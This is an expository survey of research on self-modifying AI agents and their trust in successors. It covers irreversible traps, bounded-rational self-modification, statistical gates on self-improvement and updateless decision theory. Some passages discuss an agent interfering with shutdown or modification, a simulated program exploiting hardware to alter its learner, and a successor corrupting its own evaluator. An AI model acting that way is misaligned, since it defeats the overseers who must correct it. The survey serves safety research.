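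Wyeth compares the engineer to a neuroscientist who watches a detailed recording of your brain and tries to predict what you will say next. She can't run her best model on all the data in time, so she uses a simpler model on a summary of it. This is much like having instruments that recorded only the summary. Her uncertainty is ordinary, and she can reduce it by doing experiments.

The same is true of a network, in Wyeth's view. Its designers have enough compute to run it on any particular input. They don't know which inputs it will meet, and they haven't read all the data that shaped it, but scientists routinely deal with that kind of uncertainty. Wyeth would like a "chemistry" of deep learning to replace today's alchemy. If people can align the first AI engineer that is smarter than they are, it should be able to align its own successor by similar means. Wyeth stresses that this argument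 depends on people succeeding with that first one, which nobody has yet done. Wyeth also thinks a fully general theory of computational uncertainty looks hopeless, because developing one would be about as hard as solving the major open problems of computational complexity.

This is a persuasive account of where the 90 percent would come from in practice. Wang and colleagues ran tests and counted successes rather than proving what their agents would do on a particular task. The account is weaker on the step from one generation to the next, because methods that work on one AI engineer may not work on a more capable one. The Huxley-Gödel study found that even skill at ordinary programming is a poor guide to the quality of later generations.

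Demski studies trust because, as he writes in his mentor profile at MATS, intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be robust, often deliberately. The predecessor's 90 successes therefore support the next bet only if the successor will treat that bet as it treated the tests. Demski thinks that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that researchers still don't know how to construct an argument that one agent can trust another.

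This problem would arise whether the predecessor's uncertainty was computational or empirical, so it doesn't refute Wyeth's main claim. But it means that ordinary experimental statistics may not be enough. An agent that works for weeks also partly determines what it will see, so its designers can't run it in advance on the inputs that will matter.

Demski and colleagues also want theorems about trust for other purposes, including understanding people's trust in AI systems. Another aim is to understand when an AI system would trust people, and so not want to interfere when they try to modify it or shut it down. Wyeth has some sympathy for these broader aims, and for using the theory to define what a person would want after thinking for longer. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that they are a long way from being able to draw much practical advice from their theorems.

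## Changes that cannot be undone

Tests and track records help an agent choose a successor because a bad successor usually does only limited damage before the agent replaces it. If the agent can't replace its successor, it can't correct a bad choice even after discovering the mistake.

A trap is an action after which the agent can no longer reach a good outcome. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with a good state, a bad state and two actions, A and B. As long as the agent takes A, it stays in the good state and gets a reward of 1 each round. If it ever takes B, it moves to the bad state and gets no reward from then on, whatever it does. In a second environment, the roles of A and B are swapped.

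The two environments look the same before the first press, so the agent presses B with the same probability $p$ in both. Over 1,000 rounds the best policy earns 1,000 in each. The agent's expected regret is therefore at least $1000p$ in the first environment and at least $1000(1-p)$ in the second. These add up to 1,000, so one of them is at least 500. The same argument works for any number of rounds, so in one of the environments the agent's average regret never falls below 0.5 per round, and no learner can have vanishing regret in both.

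*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most learning theory avoids it by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets the environment from time to time. Some theorists instead compare the agent's performance with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in the bad state performs perfectly, because its choice of button no longer matters.

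Learning algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. If one of two buttons is fatal, an agent that picks a button at random once in 100 rounds has a 0.5 percent chance per round of pressing the fatal one this way, and a more than 99 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 rounds. A BRIA has the same problem because it must keep testing the advice it rejects.

A Bayesian agent can still choose the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. If it thinks A is safe with probability 0.9, it should press A, and it expects to earn 900. Kosoy observes in *Computational complexity of RL with traps* that this standard remains well defined when there are traps, though the best plan may be very hard to compute. How well that plan works also depends on how accurate the agent's prior is.

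### When the learner is what changes

A robot that takes a bad road still has the program that chose the road, so it can notice the mistake and turn back. If it replaces that program, the agent that would have learned from the mistake no longer exists. The successor might measure success differently or be unable to write the old program again. For instance, if a robot saved time by deleting the routine that compares its forecasts with what happened, it would never see the evidence that the deletion was a mistake.

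A self-modification may be a trap if it is permanent, but it isn't one if somebody else keeps a copy of the old program and can restore it in time.

Demski and colleagues point out that an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change. The same is true of an endless chain of modifications in which each causes the next. Suppose one successor earns 0.8 per round forever, and another earns 0.8 per round for a million rounds and nothing afterwards. The two would have identical records for the first million rounds, and for any longer record there is another bad successor that fails just after the record ends.

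### How a small error can grow

Everitt and colleagues showed that the ability to rewrite itself need not harm an ideal agent. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent is slightly less than ideal.

They used the same model, in which every action also sets the agent's next policy. Utility lies between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ an agent's total discounted utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

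Tětek and colleagues studied four imperfections. The examples below use $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01, except that the impatient agent uses $\gamma = 0.8$ instead of the correct 0.9.

| Agent | What is wrong | Bound on the value lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimizer | Its choices are worth up to $\epsilon$ less than the best | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ at step $t$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 at step 67 |
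| Misaligned | Its utility function is off by up to $\epsilon$ per step | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Ignorant | Its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Impatient | Its discount factor $\gamma$ is below the correct one, $\gamma^*$ | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$ | 4.4 |

In the last row, $k$ is the number of steps the agent's discounting takes to halve the value of a reward. All four bounds describe the worst case, and each is accurate to within a small constant factor.

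Only the first bound grows with time, and it grows exponentially. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as a loss of only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$ at step 1 tolerates a loss of $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. Each of its policies installs the next one. The first 66 earn 1 per step and all the later ones earn nothing, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, earning 1 per step forever after step 66 would be worth only $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$ at step 1, so the first policy is within 0.01 of the best.

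If the original policy took over again at step 67, it would earn 1 per step for another 66 steps. More generally, wherever the original policy would still be within $\epsilon$ of the best, going back to it loses at most $\epsilon$ and may gain far more. A protected copy of the first program would therefore be a safeguard with little downside, provided that something other than the current policy decides when to use it.

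The bound also applies to the loss averaged over what the agent might see. If some observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, the agent can install a successor that throws away a future worth 9 whenever that happens, because the average loss is only 0.009.

The other three imperfections are harmless only in the sense that the power to self-modify doesn't make them worse. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or goals still optimizes perfectly for them, so it won't install a policy that does worse by those beliefs and goals. But the errors themselves can do a lot of damage. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. Careful use never breaks it, and careless use breaks it 2 percent of the time. An agent that puts the risk at 1 percent either way is off by only 0.01, but it has no reason to be careful. It can therefore fall into a trap, the broken machine, without modifying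 itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that is careless loses about two thirds of what it could have had.

Tětek and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that every imperfect optimizer will decay like this. Someone who really cares less about later steps loses at most $\epsilon$. The result matters when the designers care about the distant future and added the discount only to make planning manageable. Telling the agent how large its error is might not help, because its reasoning about that error would be subject to the same error.

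### Experimenting on computations

Kosoy's answer to traps is for the agent to keep its prior about the physical world and use computation to find out which plan is best according to that prior. The agent can't generally find out by experiment which hypothesis about the physical world is true, because an experiment may be fatal. With enough computing power, though, it can learn what programs output, because a wrong prediction about one program doesn't stop it from running another.

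Suppose which button is fatal depends on the output of a long program built into the panel. An agent with a copy of the program can run it first and then press the safe button. If it depends instead on how a technician connected two wires, no computation will help, and the agent has to rely on its prior.

Kosoy's design has three parts. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer. The Learner starts and stops programs on the Simulator and reads the results. The Controller is another general-purpose computer and the only part connected to the agent's sensors and motors. During training, the Learner experiments on the Simulator and receives no information from the outside world. At the end, it writes a program for the Controller, which runs it in the real world. The Learner therefore designs its successor by thought experiment, which can include rough simulations of a plan's consequences.

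The learning criterion compares two expected losses for the same agent at each amount of training time from 1 unit to $N$ units. The first is the loss if the Learner follows its actual rule. The second is the smallest loss any rule could achieve with that much training, given the true hypothesis about what programs output and holding fixed what the Learner does with less training. The average difference must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. Both losses are worst cases over a set of probabilities, as usual for an infra-Bayesian agent.

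Because the criterion judges each amount of training separately, the Learner can't sacrifice its later performance by falling into a trap during training. Kosoy also scales the permitted difference by how likely it is that a copy of the agent exists, so that an agent can't do badly and still meet the criterion just because it rarely exists. She lets the Learner choose its experiments at random because, if it always checked a program on predictable inputs, the worst case would be a program that misbehaves on all other inputs.

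Both losses use the same prior about physics, so an agent can fail the criterion only through mathematical ignorance. An agent can fully satisfy it even if its prior wrongly favors the fatal button. The criterion also doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt. Kosoy proposes it as a standard for learning algorithms but doesn't supply one that meets it.

The criterion also ignores the side effects of running experiments. Running a program uses electricity and warms the room, and if the program simulates a mind, running it might be wrong in itself. If these effects counted, there might be programs the agent must never run, and the Simulator would contain traps too. Kosoy defends the omission as fair, arguing that an agent should be judged by its decisions and not by its private thinking.

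A program in the Simulator might still affect the world, for example by exploiting a hardware fault to change what the Learner writes. Kosoy thinks this is unlikely during training because nothing in the Simulator receives outside observations from which it could learn to mount an attack. During deployment, the theory accounts for the consequences of the Controller's program, but not for those of the particular way the hardware runs it. She adds that the agent might be able to modify itself to be safer, but that this would probably require a carefully shaped prior.

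The argument about training is less reassuring when the Learner simulates its own plans. Those simulations use a prior about physics, which may describe the kind of hardware they run on, so a clever simulated program might infer a lot about its surroundings without a camera.

### Asking someone who knows

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand a round over to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The adviser can be quite bad at the job, as long as it never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small fixed chance of taking an optimal action. For the two buttons, one delegation is enough, because whichever button the adviser presses is safe.

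The general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It draws one according to their current probabilities and, for a while, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take that action. If so, the action should be safe and the agent takes it; otherwise it delegates to the adviser.

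Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be roughly the number of rounds the agent plans for. Kosoy proved that the agent's regret grows no faster than $h^{3/4}$ and its delegations no faster than about $h^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, an agent that plans for 10,000 rounds has a regret of at most 1,000, or 10 percent of $h$, and asks for help at most 10 times. For an agent that plans for 100 million rounds, the limits are a regret of a million, or 1 percent of $h$, and 100 requests for help. However, the constants grow faster than the number of hypotheses, and with 100 hypotheses they multiply both limits by more than 1,000.

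Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to worlds with infinitely many states, where the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation isn't similar enough to earlier ones. Its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. But if describing a state takes $n$ numbers, the regret bound grows as the number of rounds raised to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. When $n = 10$, halving the bound on average regret per round takes about four million times as many rounds.

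Both methods need somebody who recognizes traps. If the action is to install a smarter successor, the adviser must be able to judge that successor, which the predecessor couldn't do. Similarity between programs is also a poor guide to how they behave, since changing one character can change everything a program does.

### Limiting the changes

Kosoy has also suggested that an agent could begin with a list of actions it knows to be safe. It explores only those, learns from the results, adds any action it is now certain is safe, and repeats. It may discover an excellent policy, or it may get stuck with a short list. The principle is to be optimistic when testing an action risks little and pessimistic when it risks a lot.

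*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns a different limit, on how flexible an agent's learning method may become. A very flexible method can fit a record of 100 coin tosses perfectly and still predict nothing about the next toss. The paper proves that the standard guarantees for learning from limited data survive self-modification if and only if one fixed limit applies to the combined flexibility of all the methods the agent could ever reach, so it isn't enough to check that each rewrite adds only a little flexibility. A successor can stay within this limit and still have the wrong goal.

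### Tests with a fixed error budget

An agent could instead allow any change that passes a statistical test. As in Yudkowsky's argument for demanding proof, a fixed error rate adds up over a long chain. If each test wrongly accepts a worthless successor 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 100 worthless proposals is $1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$. To keep the chance of ever making this mistake below $\delta$, the agent can give each test $k$ its own error rate $\alpha_k$ and make sure that the rates add up to no more than $\delta$. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest

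$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac1k - \frac1{k+1}\right)$$

When you add these up, each $\frac{1}{k+1}$ cancels the next $\frac1k$, so the total after $K$ tests is $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which is less than $\delta$. With a budget of 5 percent, the first test may err 2.5 percent of the time, the tenth 0.045 percent, and the hundredth 0.0005 percent. The rates have to shrink fast enough, because rates of $\delta/k$ also tend to zero but their sum grows without bound.

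Wu and colleagues prove that, if the tests are valid, the probability that the agent ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most $\delta$. Each test needs new evidence, collected after the agent has chosen the candidate. The agent can rewrite the rest of itself, but the candidate mustn't be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget.

Stricter tests need more evidence, though the increase is modest. Suppose a successor is better by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent wants a 90 percent chance of accepting it. According to a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 2,400 comparisons are enough at the first test, 5,000 at the hundredth and 9,900 at the millionth. The size of the improvement matters far more, since an improvement of 0.01 needs 100 times as many comparisons.

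If the amount of evidence per test can't grow, the agent eventually stops improving. Suppose no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good successor as for a worthless one. If a worthless successor passes test $k$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$, a good one passes with probability at most $1000\alpha_k$. When the $\alpha_k$ sum to at most 0.05, the agent can expect to accept at most 50 successors in total, however many good ones it finds.

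Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates a similar limit. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap, with averages one standard deviation apart, and the agent may accept only one unsafe change per million proposals on average. It can then expect to accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe would accept 500,000 if it could prove half of the safe changes, because a sound proof never approves an unsafe one.

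Scrivens gives a simple example of such a gate. If a program is safe with a margin $m$, and moving its parameters by one unit changes its behavior by at most $L$, then every program within a distance $m/L$ of it is safe. A gate of this kind accepted 35 percent of the safe changes to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but for the larger changes the proof relied on an estimate of $L$.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) loosen the requirement in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. They limit the expected share of bad updates among those the agent accepts, so each acceptance allows later tests to be more lenient. They tried this on agents that edit their own prompts and tools. When the agents accepted every update with a higher validation score, on average, 45.6 percent of the accepted updates weren't real improvements. With the new test, the figure was 2.8 percent,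 and the agents' final scores were higher than with the stricter statistical tests.

That is a good trade for updates that someone can reverse. Limiting the share does not guard against traps, because one fatal update among 100 is only 1 percent. The guarantee also permits any loss smaller than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 percentage point, 50 updates that each lose 0.9 points lose 45 points in total without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues note that researchers found the same problem, called bio-creep, in rules for approving updates to medical software.

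There is little evidence that a shrinking budget helps in practice. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, an agent that relied on a quick check made at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of runs. With the shrinking budget, it made none in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many comparisons. With a fixed 5 percent test, it also made none and needed fewer comparisons than with the shrinking budget. In simulations where the budget prevented more errors, nearly all the prevented errors were changes that made no difference, and the agent scored lower because it also rejected more good changes.

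A successor can also change the conditions under which the agent tests the next one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a shrinking budget with a correction for such changes, but doesn't prove that the combination is safe. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable self-improvement can go.

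These tests measure average scores, which can hide a catastrophe. Suppose a warehouse program gets 90 percent of orders right, and a proposed successor gets 95 percent right but burns the warehouse down once in 10,000 orders. A test on 5,000 orders has a 61 percent chance of including no fire. Even if a simulated fire does occur, the test counts it as one failed order, the same as a wrong parcel, and the successor passes.

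## Should a successor be bound by its predecessor's early beliefs?

A predecessor can bind its successor without limiting its abilities, by committing it to a decision in advance. The successor may later learn something, perhaps a mathematical fact, that makes the commitment look like a mistake. An updateless agent honours such commitments even if it never made them explicitly, because it judges every action by its initial probabilities. Whether this is wise depends on how good those probabilities were.

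### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. Before the toss, either kind of agent would have wanted to modify itself so that it would pay, while a UDT agent pays without any modification.

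### A coin of unknown bias

In a variation, the coin is biased, and the agent starts out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. The agent watches Omega toss the coin several times before the toss that counts. How the agent should use this evidence depends on how Omega decides whether to give the $100.

In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would do on heads after seeing these same demonstration tosses. If the evidence puts the probability of heads at $q$, paying is worthwhile when

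$$100(1-q) - 10q > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \tfrac{10}{11}$$

After $n$ heads in $n$ demonstrations, the probability of another head is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine heads in nine demonstrations, this is exactly 10/11, and the agent breaks even. After ten in ten, it is 11/12, and the agent should refuse. An updateless agent makes the same choices here as one that updates.

In Version B, Omega ignores what the agent actually saw. If the final toss is tails, Omega gives the agent the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying on heads, averaged over everything the demonstrations might have shown. An updateless agent then pays no matter what it sees.

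The rule "pay after ten heads in a row", evaluated before any tosses, shows why. The chance of eleven heads in a row is 1/12, so the rule costs an average of 83 cents in either version. In Version A, it earns $100 only if a tail follows the ten heads. The chance of that whole sequence is 1/11 − 1/12 = 1/132, so the rule is worth 76 cents. In Version B, the rule adds 1/6 to the agent's overall chance of paying on heads, because one in six of the sequences that end in heads begin with ten heads. Tails comes up half the time, so the rule is worth ½ × 1/6 × 100 = $8.33, or ten times its cost, just as with a fair coin.

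So a UDT agent acts on evidence if Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account. More generally, it acts as if it had updated whenever its response to one observation barely affects how likely the other possible observations are or how well things go after them. Most everyday decisions are like this. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way.

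### When the coin is a mathematical fact

The same problem can use a binary digit of π that the predecessor can't compute instead of a coin. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is 1. If the digit is 0, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid had it been 1. Provided that Omega didn't choose the digit to its own advantage, the predecessor gives each value a probability of 1/2 and again values paying at $45.

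A faster successor may be able to compute the digit. If it finds a 1, the case in which it would have received $100 was never possible, because that case contradicts the definition of π. The predecessor still wants the successor to pay. An agent that pays is logically updateless, meaning it judges its actions by what it believed before it did the calculation.

An agent that would refuse after computing the digit has a reason not to compute it, even if the digit would be useful for something else. It could learn the digit and use it only for other purposes, but it would have to settle on that rule beforehand, because a decision about whether to use the digit made after seeing it would depend on the digit.

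### The case for binding

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) presents the main argument for binding a successor as the view of an imaginary critic. An agent that updates will disagree with its earlier self about what to do, so the earlier self has a reason to remove the updating. In the mugging, a predecessor expects to do 45 worse if it lets its successor refuse than if it designs the successor to pay.

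The same incentive arises in conflicts less contrived than muggings. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict how she will respond. If she would swerve when her opponent keeps going, the opponent keeps going and she gets −1. If she would never swerve, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. If they crash, she gets −10.

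Alice therefore gains by committing never to swerve, and she should do so before anyone commits against her. Macé and colleagues worry that this incentive could lead early AI systems to commit before they have considered everything relevant. For example, Alice may not have considered that the other driver might be crazy and never swerve. If the probability of this is $p$, her commitment is worth $-10p$, while being willing to swerve is worth $-1$. The commitment is a mistake if $p$ is above $1/10$.

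### The case against

A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent relying on those prices would make "basically arbitrary" judgments.

Demski's essay illustrates the danger with Lizard World. Suppose an agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to living on Earth and 1/2 to living in a world run by lizards. The lizards like agents that update, so they reward any agent that would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is $1,000, refusing has an expected value of $500 under the agent's prior, while paying has an expected value of only 0.5 × $45 = $22.50. A UDT agent on Earth will therefore refuse, even after decades without any sign of the lizards.

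A commenter objects that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. For example, a Bayesian might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski replies that evidence can lower an ordinary Bayesian's probability for such a god, while the UDT agent keeps using the probability it began with. Another commenter suggests that worlds with the opposite reward might cancel out the lizards. Demski accepts that he overstated how often the problem would arise, but doubts that everything would cancel.

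He also imagines that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to an agent that pays. A UDT agent judges each payment by its prior, under which paying in the hundredth week is worth as much as paying in the first, so it pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 because of an outcome that didn't happen. Readers disagree about whether this is foolish. One says they would pay every time if Omega used a coin, but leans towards never paying if it used a digit of π.

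### Making changes of mind count as evidence

An agent that is updateless about mathematics needs probabilities for what it will believe after more thought. In Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, these probabilities are the prices of the very long sentences that describe later price lists. If the agent supposes that a later day's price list will be $Q$, it must adopt the prices in $Q$. If it supposes lists for several different days, it adopts the prices in the list for the latest day.

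The construction rounds the prices so that only finitely many lists are possible, and the rounding has to become finer quickly enough. Each day's actual list must also join the established facts from which the inductor learns. The result is still a logical inductor because the definition doesn't restrict the prices of such long sentences.

Suppose the predecessor prices "the digit is 1" at 50 cents and thinks tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 1 cent or 99 cents. It can treat tomorrow's price like a coin toss it hasn't seen, and ask whether its successor should pay if the price is 99 cents.

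To answer, it also needs sensible expectations about what would happen if the successor paid after a particular price list. Demski and colleagues suggest two extra conditions that would help. Under the condition about general claims, which Soto proposed, a predecessor that believes Omega will reward it for being willing to pay after any list must also believe this about each particular list. The condition about expected totals lets the predecessor combine the possible gain of $100 with the possible loss of $10.

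Even if these conditions let UDT 1.0 run on an inductor, as Demski and colleagues conjecture, the agent would still use the inductor's early prices as its prior. They would like a prior that makes the agent act on later mathematical discoveries unless it has a good reason not to, as in Version A, but they don't know how to guarantee this.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski had earlier tried to avoid the worst of the early prices by running a logical inductor for a short time and then having it choose a policy for using the results of a longer run. This handles several of the standard test problems, but he didn't expect it to give the kind of insight a real solution would. The designer also has to decide how long the first run should be. If it is too short, the policy reflects arbitrary prices, and if it is too long, the inductor may already have worked out the digit.

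### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. Suppose Alice sees the other driver keep going, and only then realizes that some drivers are crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her commitment. If she is open-minded, she works out the probability she should have given to a crazy driver at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. She swerves if that probability is above 1/10.

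Alice only corrects an omission. She doesn't treat what she saw as evidence that the driver is crazy, as she would in ordinary updating. An open-minded agent therefore still pays Omega after the coin lands heads, because it had already considered that outcome.

But other agents can exploit open-mindedness. A sane driver could keep going to make Alice think of crazy drivers, and she would get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality. They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might want a closed-minded successor. A fixed policy might take less computing, the agent might distrust the beliefs or preferences its successor would develop, or others might respond better to a successor they can easily predict.

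They leave uncertainty about mathematics for later work. Under their rule, the agent should ignore how a coin landed but change its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. The rule doesn't determine which of these computing a digit of π is like.

Demski argues that an agent may have good reason to revise its prior even if it hasn't overlooked anything. He asks his critic which prior to give an updateless superintelligence that already has the right goals. The critic chooses the prior that people have. But nobody can write that prior down, so the AI would have to study people to find out what it is, and the critic agrees that it should learn from what it finds. Demski says the same of any agent still working out which prior it ought to endorse.

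He describes a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent uses UDT with beliefs that lag behind what it knows but must eventually include every observation. Suppose an agent always uses its beliefs from a year ago. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its year-old beliefs don't include this week's toss. If Omega keeps referring to the same toss, the agent pays for a year and then stops. It also stops obeying the lizards a year after learning that it lives on Earth.

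However, such an agent has a reason to modify itself, because by its original beliefs, the payments that its successor will refuse to make are still worth making. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a strict requirement, and uses it mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn. Nobody has established whether some broad prior would let ordinary UDT satisfy Eventual Learning.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

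Another possibility is for the agent's hypotheses to bargain with one another. In a rough example, Demski imagines that Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, always about the same toss, and that the agent starts with $500. For each payment, the agent would have received $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. One standard bargaining rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' final wealth:

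| Payments | Wealth if the coin favours the agent | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops.

Demski developed this into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). His example is an AI that thinks people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The expected value is 95 if the AI finds out and acts on the answer, and 50 if it always makes rainbows. An AI that follows ordinary UDT therefore learns what people want.

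But suppose people who value puppies also care whether there would have been puppies if people had valued rainbows, and people who value rainbows care whether there would have been rainbows if people had valued puppies. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If people value rainbows, always making rainbows then counts twice, so its expected value is 0.5 × 200 = 100, while acting on the answer is still worth 95. A UDT agent will therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

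Geometric UDT starts from what an agent that updates would do, and changes this only if the change increases the value under the hypotheses. Always making rainbows would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0, so the agent goes on making whatever people value. Suppose instead that, under each hypothesis, the agent could give up 10 units of value to add 100 under the other. Doing this in both cases would add a net 90 under each hypothesis, so the agent would do it.

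The result depends on how the designer divides the prior into parties. If "heads" and "tails" are separate parties in the original mugging, the heads party pays $10 and gets nothing, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single party, the agent pays. According to *Coherent Care*, an agent with only one party follows ordinary UDT, and an agent with a fine enough division updates on everything.

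Demski acknowledges another weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no change can be an improvement under both, so the product of the gains is always zero and the method gives no reason to make any trade. A very broad set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs. A commenter questions the motivation, arguing that if both hypotheses give equal weight to all worlds, the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski replies that the even odds represent ignorance about what people actually value, and that if they value puppies, a universe full of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe.

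### New digits and reused digits

In a mathematical mugging, Kosoy's agents pay Omega if it uses a new digit each time and refuse if it reuses the same digit indefinitely.

This follows from her learning criterion, which compares the agent's average loss with the smallest it could have had if it knew what programs output. If Omega reuses a digit that is 1, the agent loses $10 every time it pays and gets nothing back. To keep its average loss close to the minimum, it has to learn to refuse. If Omega uses new digits that the agent can't predict, about half of them will be 0, and a policy of paying will earn about $45 per round.

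Kosoy thinks this arguably resolves the conflict that Demski found between learning and being updateless. She hasn't worked out exactly when her agents would behave like updateless ones, or what makes a digit "new". A digit that the agent has never seen but could easily compute presumably shouldn't count as new. Demski similarly suggests that an agent can regard a coin as fair if its toss belongs to a long sequence that is about half heads and has no pattern the agent could exploit.

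Under Kosoy's answer, the predecessor still has a motive to bind its successor. If it gives a reused digit even odds and judges by those odds alone, it expects to gain from a successor that pays every time.

### The 2025 critique

Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that updateless theories demand too much consistency. Bayesians have good arguments that an agent's beliefs should be consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Bayesians usually reply that agents with reasonable priors will come to agree as they see more evidence. An updateless agent can't rely on this because it keeps using its prior.

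It is also unclear which prior an updateless agent should use. Wyeth found that updateless decision theorists don't agree on how early an agent's commitments should start. In the strongest version, the commitments start before the agent exists, when it could know only what pure reason establishes. Being updateless about mathematics makes the problem worse, because one early mistake about a mathematical fact could make an agent follow a bad strategy forever.

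Wyeth proposes instead that an EDT agent use everything it currently knows to choose commitments for its later self. Researchers call the result "Son of EDT". This agent pays in a mugging if it foresaw that kind of situation before learning the coin's result, and it doesn't have to honour commitments it would have made but didn't. But it could start committing itself as soon as someone switches it on, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth compares this to giving a newborn agent a screwdriver to modify itself with, and thinks it is safe only if someone can undo the changes and restart the agent. Doing some mathematics before each commitment would also help. EDT doesn't tile, so the agent might end up with a policy that is very hard to understand.

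Wyeth concedes that UDT may contain a solution, such as a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent is intelligent. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay doubts that any general solution exists, because an agent can't tell in advance which facts it will regret learning, and at each decision it must either use what it has learned or ignore it. Demski answers that an agent facing many decisions can do some of each. For instance, it could pay Omega a limited number of times and get part of the benefit of being updateless without losing too much in any one world.

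*Coherent Care* defends UDT by judging decision theories as designs for agents. If the designer supplies an accurate prior, agents that pay Omega do better on average than agents that refuse. It accepts that having to supply a prior is a drawback, particularly since the designer must decide which mathematical truths to include. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT also needs information about causes. One remedy it mentions is for the agent to store its prior alongside its current beliefs. A successor could then inherit both and revise the prior if it found a mistake there.
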